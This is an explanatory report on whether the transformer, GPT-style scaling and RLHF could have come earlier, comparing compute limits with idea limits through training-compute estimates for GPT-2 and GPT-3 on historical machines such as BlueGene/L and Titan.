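# Were the major advances in deep learning limited by compute or by ideas? Arguments that they could have come earlier

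## The question and the advances it concerns

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses neural networks, large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Chatbots such as ChatGPT rely on three advances that researchers published between 2017 and 2022. The first is the transformer, a neural network design. The second is the practice of training ever larger transformers to predict text, which produced the GPT models. The third is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which adjusts such a model towards outputs that people prefer. People disagree about whether these advances could have come years earlier. Some think researchers first needed better computers, while others think nobody had yet had the ideas, or believed in them enough to try them.

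The blogger dynomight calculates that a supercomputer from 2005 would have needed about 41 days to train GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Training GPT-2 took roughly 10²¹ arithmetic operations. BlueGene/L, which IBM built for the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, could perform 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second by November 2005. The calculation assumes that the machine ran at its full rated speed throughout and that its operators knew exactly what to run, which nobody in 2005 did. Even so, a computer that looks big enough to train GPT-2 existed more than thirteen years before the model was announced.

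### How training works and what it costs

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by, called parameters, start out random. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its task in pre-training is to predict the next token in a very large collection of text.

Training repeats one cycle. The network takes in a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token that might come next; this is the forward pass. The training program then calculates the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next, so a confident wrong guess produces a large loss. Next, the program works back through the network to find how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss. This is the backward pass. Finally, it moves every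 parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and takes the next stretch of text. Everything the finished model can do, including its use of grammar and facts, comes from many of these small corrections.

This report measures compute in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. A training run of 10²¹ FLOP is the same amount of work whether it takes a week or a decade. "Compute" below always means the total number of operations. Some papers use petaflop/s-days instead. One petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

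One of the two usual ways to estimate the compute of a run starts from the hardware. The European Commission (2025), whose rules for AI models depend partly on training compute, gives the formula as number of chips × seconds of use × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation. Utilisation is the share of the peak that the run achieves, and it is always below one because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other. In one of the Commission's examples, an image model took 200,000 chip-hours on processors with a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At an assumed utilisation of 50%, that comes to about 10²³ FLOP.

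The other way needs no knowledge of the hardware, which makes it the handier one for asking what an older machine could have done. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, set out the reasoning. In the forward pass each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, because it has to work out the effect on the loss both of the parameters and of the intermediate values passing between the network's layers, and each of these jobs takes about as long as a forward pass. That adds 4 FLOP and brings the total to 6 per parameter per token:

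C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on.

OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 is a good example because *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports every number in the calculation. The model has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The paper lists 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. The small difference comes from rounding the parameter count.

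The rule ignores the operations by which a transformer compares tokens with one another, though Brown and colleagues put these at typically under 10% of the total for the models they examined. Some newer networks use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token, and for those N has to be the number in use. With that adjustment, the rule is still used. *ÜberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, calls it "the standard approximation" and applies it to recent open models. These show that parameter count alone is a poor guide to training compute. One has only 8 billion parameters but was trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than five times the figure for GPT-3.

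In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) compared 23 estimates by each method and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. BlueGene/L became four times faster between its first installation in 2004 and November 2005, so an error of that size shifts the date at which a machine was fast enough by only months.

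A more serious gap is that 6ND covers only the final training run, which produces the published model. The Commission's guidelines let companies leave exploratory research and failed experiments out of the compute they report, which is reasonable for a regulator interested in the finished product. A historian has much less reason to leave them out, because researchers had to find the method before the final run was possible, and that search also used compute.

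### The three advances

In June 2017, eight researchers at Google introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). They were working on machine translation. The leading networks for language at the time were recurrent, and the best known was the LSTM (long short-term memory). A recurrent network reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, so it cannot start on the tenth token until it has finished the ninth. This is a poor fit for a graphics processor (GPU), whose strength is doing thousands of operations at once.

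The transformer has no running summary. For every token it computes three lists of numbers, a query, a key and a value. How well one token's query matches another token's key decides how much of the second token's value goes into the updated representation of the first. In symbols,

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where Q, K and V stack up the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, dₖ is the length of each key, and softmax converts the matching scores into weights that add up to one. The division by √dₖ keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. All of this is matrix multiplication, so the whole text can go through together. The number of steps that must happen one after another stays constant however long the text is, whereas in a recurrent network it rises with every token. There is a price, which is that comparing every token with every other makes the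 work grow with the square of the text's length.

Recurrent networks had already used attention as an added component; the transformer was new in dropping the recurrence. Vaswani and colleagues reported two main models. The larger trained for 3.5 days on a single machine with eight GPUs, using 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the smaller trained for twelve hours, using 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. On a standard English-to-German test, the larger model scored 28.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. This was about two points above the best earlier systems, which combined several networks and had used roughly three to eight times as much compute. The first transformer therefore took little compute to train by the standards of its year, though it was a translation system and far from a general-purpose chatbot.

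GPT-style scaling kept the transformer but changed the task and increased the size. The first GPT, in 2018, had about 100 million parameters. GPT-2 followed in February 2019 with 1.5 billion, trained on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes it as "a direct scale-up of GPT", trained on more than ten times the data. GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next word, yet it could write coherent paragraphs and do rudimentary translation and summarising.

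OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 gave no compute figure, so the 10²¹ FLOP in the opening puzzle is an outside estimate. The blogger dynomight calculates that a single pass over the training text would have needed only 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP, but the training made several passes, and the highest estimates dynomight collected are around 2.5 × 10²¹. Brown and colleagues later gave a figure of "tens of petaflop/s-days", which means at least 10²¹ FLOP or so. The estimate of 10²¹ therefore looks about right, though perhaps a little low. The run was not very expensive. Andrej Karpathy, in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, says it used 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for a week, or about $43,000 at 2019 rental prices.

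Evidence then emerged that scaling up would keep improving language models. In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues reported that a language model's loss falls as a smooth power law in compute, C, roughly in proportion to C^−0.05 when the model's size suits the budget. Ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Some of the trends they measured held across more than seven orders of magnitude, so a laboratory could predict how well a much larger run would do before paying for it. GPT-3 followed in May 2020. Given a few examples of a task in its input, it could often perform the task with no change to its parameters. Brown and colleagues describe the training as similar to GPT-2's, with "relatively straightforward scaling up" of the model and the data.

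RLHF addresses a different shortcoming, which is that a model trained to continue text does not reliably do what a user asks. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a user asks, in French, for a short story about a frog who travels to ancient Greece. GPT-3 responded with three more story assignments, a plausible continuation if the text were a list of exercises. InstructGPT, which is GPT-3 after RLHF, began the story.

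The procedure, which Ouyang and colleagues published in March 2022, has three steps. First, contractors write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 is trained on them by supervised learning. Second, contractors rank several outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, and a separate network, called the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Third, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its outputs score highly with the reward model. About 40 contractors produced the answers and rankings. The method dates from 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. OpenAI used it again for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

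RLHF took little compute compared with pre-training. The first step took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the final reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pre-train GPT-3. Labellers preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. But RLHF starts from a pre-trained model, so any estimate of when the whole process could have been done should include the compute for pre-training. For a model with 1.3 billion parameters, Brown and colleagues report about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP of pre-training, which is close to the figure for GPT-2.

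| Model | Published | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 2017 transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer (larger model) | June 2017 | 213 million | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | about 10²¹ (estimate) | about 40 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | about 14,000 |
| InstructGPT, reinforcement learning step only | March 2022 | 175 billion | 5.2 × 10²¹, on top of GPT-3 | about 230 |

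These advances required such different amounts of compute that the answer to whether they could have come earlier may well differ for each advance. A computer that could have trained the 2017 translation model in an afternoon would have needed years to train GPT-3.

### Why the answer matters

The question is partly historical, but it matters mostly because it bears on whether researchers who thought faster would make progress sooner. If ideas were the constraint, researchers who thought a hundred times faster than the real ones, with the same computers, would have arrived at the transformer and the GPT models much sooner. If hardware was the constraint, they would have run out of useful things to do and waited for the chips. This matters in practice now because AI systems do some of the work of AI research, and forecasts of how much they will accelerate it depend on which constraint mattered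 more.

Views on this question fall into two broad camps. One holds that hardware was the limit. In *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, an MIT FutureTech essay, Zach Brown and Alex Fogelson call the efficiency of computing hardware the binding constraint on AI over the past seventy years. The other camp holds that people lacked knowledge, either of the methods themselves or just of the fact that they would work. Dynomight leans this way, and suspects that people would have built language models earlier if they had simply known that 10²¹ FLOP of training on text would yield something useful.

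Few people think that compute alone or ideas alone limited deep learning, and the evidence does not separate the two neatly. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found in small-scale experiments that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the compute available, so the value of the idea depended partly on the hardware people had.

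## What it means to be limited by compute or by ideas

An advance is compute-limited if more compute would have made it happen earlier but more thinking would not. It is idea-limited if more or faster thinking would have made it happen earlier on the same hardware. Both are claims about what would have happened under different conditions, so listing what an advance used is not enough to establish either.

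### A marginal test

Applying these definitions to an advance means estimating how much earlier it would have arrived in two hypothetical cases. In the first, researchers have ten times as much compute from some earlier date but think no faster. In the second, they think ten times as fast from that date but use the computers they really had. The years saved in each case measure how much a shortage of that input delayed the advance. This is a marginal test because it adds to one input while holding the other fixed. The result depends on how large the addition is and when it comes, so "compute was the bottleneck" is an incomplete claim without those two details.

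Suppose, using hypothetical dates, that someone had an idea in 2005 but hardware that could run it became affordable only in 2012. The advance would arrive in 2012, and faster thinking after 2005 would not have made it arrive sooner. More compute could have brought it forward by seven years at most, because nobody had the idea before 2005. If the idea had also come in 2012, neither more compute nor faster thinking alone would have brought the advance forward, but both together might have done so by years.

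Research rarely divides cleanly into a part limited by ideas and a part limited by compute, because the result of one experiment usually suggests the next idea. In a 24-month project, for example, researchers might spend 12 months thinking and 12 months waiting for training runs to finish. Either thinking ten times faster or using computers ten times faster would shorten the project to 13.2 months, and doing both would shorten it to 2.4. It would be wrong to call either one "the" constraint, since both limit the project. Economists call a formula that relates inputs to output a production function.

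An advance can need an input without being held up by it. Zach Brown and Fogelson, in the MIT FutureTech essay, name four inputs to modern AI (algorithms, data, efficient hardware and money) and say that growth in each was "necessary". They also single out hardware efficiency as the binding constraint, and the two claims are consistent. GPT-3, for example, needed the transformer, but by 2020 the transformer had been public for three years, so OpenAI was not waiting for it. GPT-3's need for the transformer therefore does not show that it was limited by ideas. Similarly, no computer of 1990 could have trained GPT-3, but that does not show that a lack of compute delayed it in 2019.

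A further difficulty is that compute and ideas affect each other. Brown and Fogelson argue that with more compute, researchers would also have found the missing algorithms sooner, because impressive results would have shown which directions were promising and attracted more people and investment. If that is right, an advance can depend on a missing idea and still be compute-limited, because a bigger computer was the quickest way to find the idea. They cite a 1990 review by Bernard Widrow and Michael Lehr, who wrote that the speed of ordinary computers kept neural networks small. This is good evidence that compute limited the size of networks, but weaker evidence that larger networks would have led anyone to a particular idea.

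Good judgement also affects how much compute research needs. A researcher who can predict which experiments will fail gets more out of the same computer, so some of what looks like a shortage of compute may be due to poor judgement.

### Four questions in one

"Could it have come earlier?" sounds like a single question, but people who ask it may mean any of these:

1. Could a computer of the time have trained the finished design?
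2. Would the design have beaten the alternatives of the time?
3. Could researchers of the time have found it?
4. Would anyone have paid to try?

Dynomight's calculation about BlueGene/L suggests that a computer from 2005 could have trained GPT-2, or come close. It doesn't answer the other three questions.

A computer can be fast enough to train a neural network but too slow for that network to beat simpler methods. In 1995 Sebastian Thrun trained a network called NeuroChess to play chess. According to Andrey Kurenkov's *A Brief History of Neural Nets and Deep Learning* (Skynet Today, 2020), it played better than a novice but much worse than GNU-Chess, an older conventional program. Thrun blamed the time the network took to judge positions, about a hundred times what a simple linear formula took, so it could judge too few of them in the time allowed for a move.

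The essayist gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, thinks this was a general trap for neural networks. When compute and data are scarce, researchers get better results by building their own knowledge of a problem into the program. The general methods that would win with more compute therefore do worst early on, and few people work on them. Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale experiments fit this account, since the transformer's advantage over the LSTM shrank as compute decreased. A full-size GPT-2 would surely have beaten the language models of 2005, but most people would have first tried a version small enough for an ordinary university group, and its lead might have been much less impressive.

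Even with enough compute to train a model once, researchers might not have found its design. gwern describes a "Catch-22". With the right techniques, researchers could have produced demonstrations on existing supercomputers years earlier that were impressive enough to justify the cost. But to find those techniques, they first had to run many failed prototypes on the same supercomputers. On this account, progress had to wait until computers were cheap enough for people with almost no funding to afford repeated failures. Dynomight's figure of 41 days on BlueGene/L covers only one successful run. A hundred attempts at that size would have taken more than eleven years, although in practice researchers would have made most of their mistakes on smaller models.

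Finally, researchers would have needed access to the machine. BlueGene/L belonged to a nuclear weapons laboratory, which had its own uses for it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, stressed in his lecture for the 2018 Turing Award that researchers needed "convenient" compute, and a supercomputer in a weapons laboratory was very inconvenient. Neural networks were also out of favor. Hinton recalled that NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, turned down one of his papers because it had already accepted another on deep learning. In about 2009, a reviewer for another conference, ICML, wrote that papers on neural networks had no place there. A proposal to use the world's fastest computer for six weeks on a neural network would probably have gone to reviewers with similar opinions. Data and software tools could also have been obstacles.

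### Three ways to change the past

People also disagree because they imagine different changes to history. Some suppose that researchers in the past already had the finished design. Dynomight does this with GPT-2. Brown and Fogelson do it with Claude Opus, a present-day model that they take to need about 10²⁶ FLOP to train. They explicitly set aside the need for new algorithms and data, and ask what the training would have cost on older hardware. They estimate about $9 billion trillion in today's money on ENIAC, the American computer of 1946, $12 billion on Titan, the leading supercomputer of 2012, and about $105 million today. At the 25% utilisation they assume, a single Titan would have needed some 470 years, so the $12 billion is the price of many Titans.

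A calculation like this assumes the method is already known, so it leaves out the search for it. It is still useful for thinking about faster researchers, because it sets a limit on what they could have achieved. At best, they would have known the right design immediately. If the hardware of a given year could not have trained that design, faster thinking would not have produced the trained model that year unless it led to a design that needed less compute.

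In a different thought experiment, past researchers think faster but aren't told the answer. This is the one that matters for forecasts about AI research, and its outcome is harder to work out because the researchers still have to discover which of their ideas are good. Thinking faster helps them a great deal if they can do that by reasoning, but if they can only do it by training networks, they soon end up waiting for the computer. gwern thinks humans, at least, have to train networks because they are not smart enough to invent everything without trial and error or to prove that a method works without running it. This doesn't settle whether a better thinker, as opposed to a faster one, would need fewer trials.

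The remaining thought experiment is to remove an idea from history, such as the transformer, and ask what would have happened after 2017. Whether recurrent networks would have stopped improving, and whether anything like GPT-3 would have followed, depends heavily on what one removes. As Hinton describes, researchers at Google and in Montreal built recurrent networks for translation in 2014, and people then added soft attention, which lets the network look back at the original sentence as it produces each word. If only the 2017 paper were removed, many people would still know about attention, and one of them might well try it without the recurrence. Removing attention altogether could cause a much longer delay.

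If we imagine deleting an idea from history, we can learn how important it was and how soon somebody else would have had it, but not whether it could have come earlier. Even an irreplaceable idea can have arrived as soon as the hardware allowed, and an easily replaced one can have been available for twenty years before anyone noticed it.

gwern's essay can look inconsistent unless these thought experiments are kept apart. gwern writes that capabilities would have risen gradually from the 1980s if researchers had known what they were doing from the start, yet insists that there is no alternate history in which neural networks triumph in the 1970s. The first claim assumes that researchers have the complete recipe and know it works. The second assumes that they get only a single ingredient early, such as convolutions (a way of reusing one pattern detector across a whole image) or backpropagation,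 the method for the backward pass, which several people had found before it caught on in the 1980s. In gwern's view, one ingredient would have made little difference on the computers of the time. This is conjecture for convolutions and backpropagation, and the best evidence for it is the history of residual networks, in which signals can skip over layers. gwern says that researchers introduced them in the 1980s, but that the idea had no effect until others reinvented it in 2015.

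### Hard cases

Some improvements took so little compute to test that compute can hardly have been the obstacle. One is the rectified linear unit, a choice of non-linearity, the function that every artificial neuron applies to the sum of its inputs. During the backward pass, training multiplies the error signal at each layer by several numbers, including the slope of this function. A traditional choice was the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), whose slope is never more than 1/4. After ten layers, the sigmoids alone shrink the signal by a factor of at least 4¹⁰, or about a million, and the early layers barely learn. The rectified linear unit replaces the sigmoid with max(0, x), which has a slope of exactly 1 for any positive input.

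The other improvement concerns the random starting values of the weights, the parameters that multiply a neuron's inputs. The signal fades from layer to layer if these values are too small and explodes if they are too large. According to Kurenkov's history for Skynet Today, Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio showed in 2010 that scaling the starting weights differently in each layer significantly improves training. Around the same time, three research groups compared non-linearities and all found that the rectified linear unit tended to do best.

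Neither change needs a large computer. Training a network with 120,000 parameters for ten passes over 60,000 small images of handwritten digits takes about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP, at 6 operations per parameter per example. A workstation from around 1990, running at perhaps five million operations a second, would have needed about a day. Researchers lacked the right diagnosis of backpropagation's disappointing results. Hinton says that people in the 1980s had all sorts of explanations for them and that most were wrong. A popular one was that training got stuck in local optima, settings of the parameters that no small change can improve.

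By the marginal test, better initialisation and rectified linear units look limited by ideas. But Kurenkov thinks the success of GPUs prompted people to re-examine their old assumptions, so compute may have helped even here. And even if researchers had found these techniques in 1990, they might have gained little from them with the small networks and datasets of the time.

GPT-3, by contrast, was limited mostly by compute. It used mostly the same method as GPT-2, but its final training run took roughly 300 times as much compute. Karpathy put the cost of training GPT-2 at $43,000. At the same rental price, GPT-3's run would have cost about $13 million, or $5 million if the highest estimates of GPT-2's compute are right. Few research groups could spend that much on one experiment. Cheaper compute would have been more likely than a new idea about architecture to bring GPT-3 about sooner.

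GPT-3 was mainly limited by compute, but better ideas could have replaced some of the hardware. One way to measure an improvement in method is its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more compute the old method needs to match the new one. An improvement with a gain of 3 would have cut the $13 million to a little over $4 million.

It is harder to say whether compute or ideas limited the transformer, because it is unclear what should count as its arrival. Ilya Sutskever, who worked on both GPT-3 and the 2012 image-recognition network AlexNet, discussed this with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025. He distinguished the compute needed to prove an idea from the compute needed to build the best system. AlexNet needed two GPUs, he said, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64. Patel objected that the transformer did not become famous at once, and that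 it became the standard design because people validated it at higher and higher levels of compute. Sutskever agreed. The transformer took little compute if the advance is a published design that works well for translation, but far more if the advance is everyone knowing that this was the design to scale up. Sutskever made a similar point about the 1990s, when he thinks people had pretty good ideas but could run only demonstrations too small to convince anyone. He concluded that compute was the bottleneck then, but found it much less obvious that it is today.

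Hinton gave the best-known short explanation of why neural networks had failed for so long, and it mixes several kinds of limit. Skynet Today quotes him listing four problems. The first two are that labeled datasets were "thousands of times too small" and computers were "millions of times too slow". The other two are about method: "We initialized the weights in a stupid way" and "We used the wrong type of non-linearity."

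The list does not settle whether the field was short of compute or ideas, because it names four things that were wrong without giving the effect of fixing any one of them alone. Kurenkov estimates that processors became dozens of times faster after the 1990s and cites a further 70-fold gain from GPUs. Together these make a speedup of a few thousand times, so "millions" must be either a loose figure or measured from the 1980s.

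Hinton ranked the causes in the Turing lecture. He said that backpropagation works amazingly well "with a few technical advances", and that the main reason was the arrival of labelled data and convenient compute. He then called the increase in compute power "the deciding factor". Hinton took part in the work and had no obvious motive to play down ideas, many of which were his own. But he was judging after the fact, and he did not try to calculate how much each change contributed.

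A result from 2010 comes closer to separating compute from ideas. Dan Cireșan, Jürgen Schmidhuber and colleagues trained very large but plain networks on handwritten digits, using GPUs and many distorted copies of the training images. According to Skynet Today, they reached an error rate of 0.35% with ideas that had existed for decades. A much-praised 2006 method, designed by Hinton and two colleagues to make deep networks easier to train, had reached 1.25%. On this task, more compute and more varied data brought a large improvement with hardly any new method, but recognising handwritten digits is an easy problem. Two years later, AlexNet won the ImageNet competition for recognising objects in photographs, with an error rate of 15.3% against 26.2% for the runner-up. It relied on GPUs and a far larger set of labelled images, but also on rectified linear units and dropout, a new technique that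 switches off random neurons during training.

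## How early the hardware could have trained a transformer or a GPT

The easiest of the four questions to quantify is whether a computer of the time could have trained the finished design. Most of the uncertainty is about the computer's speed, because its official speed is a poor guide to how fast it would train a neural network.

### GPT-2 on BlueGene/L

To get the figure of 41 days, dynomight assumed that training GPT-2 took 10²¹ FLOP, a round number in the middle of four rough estimates. One estimate, about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, is based on internet posts saying that GPT-2 trained for two days on 256 TPU v3 chips. Another, about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, comes from DeepMind's Gopher paper and is for a model of GPT-2's size trained on 14 times as much text.

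The 2.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s that dynomight uses is the speed BlueGene/L reached on Linpack, a benchmark in which a computer solves a very large system of linear equations. TOP500 (2005), the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, lists both this speed and a theoretical peak of 3.67 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for November 2005. Linpack suits supercomputers well, and BlueGene/L ran it at 76% of its peak. The 41-day estimate therefore assumes that training a transformer would also have run at 76% of peak.

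That is optimistic. At 25% of dynomight's speed the run takes 165 days, and at 25% of the true peak it takes 126. The 25% is a guess for this machine. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, a survey of the compute behind well-known results, assumes 33% for GPUs and 17% for ordinary processors, which BlueGene/L used. At 17%, GPT-2 would have taken about 186 days, or about fifteen months if the highest estimate of its compute is also right. A realistic estimate is therefore that the fastest computer of 2005 would have needed between four months and a year or so. That is much more machine time to ask of a laboratory than six weeks, but it is still possible.

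### The price of a present-day model on old machines

MIT FutureTech's essay of May 2026 gives prices for training a much larger model, of 10²⁶ FLOP, on ENIAC, Titan and present-day hardware. That is on the large side even today. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, puts most of the Claude models released in 2026 below it.

Each price is the cost of owning or renting a machine divided by the number of operations it could do. For ENIAC, Brown and Fogelson use a building cost of $487,000 and 150 kW of electricity at two cents per kilowatt-hour, and assume the machine ran nonstop for nine years at 500 FLOP/s. For Titan, they spread $97 million over seven years and add 8,200 kW of electricity at six cents per kilowatt-hour. That comes to about $18 million per Titan-year, before adjusting for inflation, and the model needs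 about 470 Titan-years. They chose a utilisation of 25% because two language models, Claude Opus and GPT-5.5, described it as historically reasonable. The present-day price is based on an Nvidia H100 chip rented at $1.50 an hour and running at 40% of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

These sums are correct, except that the essay gives the fall in price from ENIAC to Titan as 719 trillion-fold, when its own figures give about 720 billion-fold. The prices leave out staff and software.

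Epoch AI, a research group, reached a similar price for 2012. *Introducing the Distributed Training Interactive Simulator* estimates how large a training run was possible on the GTX 580, the gaming card used to train AlexNet. The simulator models the time cards spend computing and passing data to each other. In the simulation, 16 million cards could have done 10²⁶ FLOP in three months, and the cards alone would have cost about $5 billion. Those numbers imply that the cards averaged about half their peak speed. At 25% of peak speed, the cost doubles to roughly $10 billion, close to MIT FutureTech's $12 billion for Titan. The agreement is partly luck, since Epoch AI guessed several of the inputs and counted only the cost of the cards.

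The costs of smaller training runs are more useful for the history of the GPT models. If 10²⁶ FLOP cost $12 billion on Titan, then at the same price per FLOP, GPT-2 would have cost about $120,000 in 2012 and GPT-3 about $38 million, both in today's money. Only language models the size of today's would have been hopelessly expensive to train in 2012.

### Three machines and four amounts of work

The table below gives training times at 25% of peak speed. Two GTX 580 cards, as used for AlexNet, represent what one research group could own. Dice's *Titan Tops TOP500 Supercomputing List* (2012) gives Titan's peak as 2.71 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The second workload column covers every model trained for the 2017 transformer paper, a total of about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) added up this total from the published experiments.

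| Machine | Peak FLOP/s | Smaller ("base") transformer, 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | All experiments in the transformer paper, 4 × 10¹⁹ | GPT-2, 10²¹ | GPT-3, 3.14 × 10²³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two GTX 580 cards (2012) | 3.16 × 10¹² | 48 days | 1.6 years | 40 years | 12,600 years |
| BlueGene/L (2005) | 3.67 × 10¹⁴ | 10 hours | 5 days | 126 days | 108 years |
| Titan (2012) | 2.71 × 10¹⁶ | 8 minutes | 1.6 hours | 41 hours | 536 days |

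The estimated time to train GPT-3 on BlueGene/L is 108 years, or 142 if we treat the machine's Linpack speed as its peak. Either way, GPT-3 was out of reach in 2005, although GPT-2 was feasible.

For the two gaming cards, 25% of peak looks about right or slightly low. OpenAI estimated AlexNet's compute in two ways, from the number of operations in the network and from the time two GTX 580s spent training it. Comparing the two estimates shows that the cards ran at about 31% of their peak. AlexNet was a different kind of network from a transformer, but OpenAI's figures for a 2014 translation network imply about 30%.

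The times for the base transformer are probably too long. Vaswani and colleagues got their figure of 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by multiplying twelve hours by eight GPUs and by 9.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s per GPU, rather than by counting operations. They call that speed an estimate of what each GPU sustained, but it is close to the GPU's peak, so their figure already includes unused capacity. Applying 25% utilisation to it counts that capacity twice. OpenAI's estimate for the larger transformer, which assumes 33% utilisation, is 7.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, a third of the paper's 2.3 × 10¹⁹. If the base model's figure is too high by the same factor, two GTX 580s would have trained it in about 16 days.

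### What the operation counts leave out

Training a model takes much more memory than storing its parameters. Vaswani and colleagues used an optimisation method called Adam, which in the usual 32-bit format needs four numbers for each parameter: the parameter itself, the correction the backward pass just calculated, and two running averages based on earlier corrections. That is 16 bytes per parameter, not counting the intermediate values from the forward pass. The base transformer has 65 million parameters, so it needs about 1 GB, which fits on a GTX 580 with 3 GB. The larger one has 213 million and needs 3.4 GB, so it would have had to be split between the two cards. GPT-2 needs 24 GB and GPT-3 needs 2.8 TB.

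The supercomputers had enough memory in total, but it was split into small pieces. *The BlueGene/L Supercomputer* (Bhanot, Chen and colleagues, 2002) describes a design with 65,536 nodes, each with 256 MB of memory. One copy of GPT-2 would have needed at least 94 nodes. Titan was easier to work with because it had more memory per processor. *Titan Takes #1 Spot on Top500 List with 17.59 Petaflops in LINPACK* (Shimpi, 2012) gives 6 GB for each of its 18,688 GPUs, so four or five GPUs could have held GPT-2.

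**Links between chips.** When a model is spread over many chips, they have to exchange results constantly. BlueGene/L's links were very fast relative to its slow processors. Netlib lists each link at 175 MB per second, and a node could do about 32 operations in the time one link took to send a byte. In Epoch AI's model of a GTX 580 cluster, the links between machines run at 1 GB per second, but a GTX 580 could do about 1,600 operations per byte, so it would have spent much more of its time waiting.

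The main difficulty with BlueGene/L would have been its number of nodes. If each update of GPT-2's parameters used half a million tokens, each of the 65,536 nodes would have received fewer than eight on average, so the programmers would have had to divide up the calculations inside every layer as well as the text. Engineers now do this routinely, but it took them years to learn how, and a first attempt might have reached far less than 25% of the machine's peak speed. At 5%, training GPT-2 would have taken about 21 months.

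Computers can store a number in 64 bits, 32 bits or fewer, and shorter formats are usually faster. The official speeds of BlueGene/L and Titan are for 64-bit arithmetic, which scientific simulations often need. Neural networks train well in 32 bits, and the table gives the GTX 580's 32-bit speed, which is eight times its 64-bit speed. The table therefore understates Titan's speed relative to the GTX 580's. OpenAI's survey lists the K20, a close relative of Titan's K20X chips, at 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, evidently in 32 bits. At that speed per chip, Titan's GPUs had a combined peak of at least 6.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and GPT-3 would have taken about seven months to train instead of eighteen.

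MIT FutureTech's comparison between 2012 and today has the same problem, because it uses the H100's speed for 16-bit arithmetic and Titan's for 64-bit. Using Titan's 32-bit speed would lower the price from $12 billion to about $5 billion. Part of the hardware progress since 2012 came from discovering that networks can learn with less precise numbers, which was as much an idea as an improvement in chips.

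BlueGene/L came with compilers for Fortran, C and C++, but a team wanting to train GPT-2 on it would have had to write everything else, including the backward pass and the code for splitting the model across processors. According to OpenAI, few people used GPUs for machine learning before 2012, and most of the results it surveyed from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs because few people had the software to train on more. Large-scale results from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100 GPUs, with diminishing returns from adding more.

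This makes Epoch AI's 16 million cards look rather unrealistic as history. The simulator's best plan splits the text 1,024 ways, the sequence of layers 32 ways and the calculations within each layer 512 ways, and nobody in 2012 was doing anything close to that. But the obstacle here is missing software, and a faster-thinking researcher could have written it without waiting for new chips.

A reader of dynomight's post doubted that anyone could have collected GPT-2's 40 GB of training text in 2005. OpenAI chose the pages from links that Reddit users had approved of, and Reddit only opened that year. Other sources of text existed, but they might have been worse. MIT FutureTech argues that large text collections also depended on hardware, because they needed cheap personal computers and a huge number of internet users. Collecting text is much less of a problem for the original transformer, because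 its English-to-German model learned from only 4.5 million sentence pairs.

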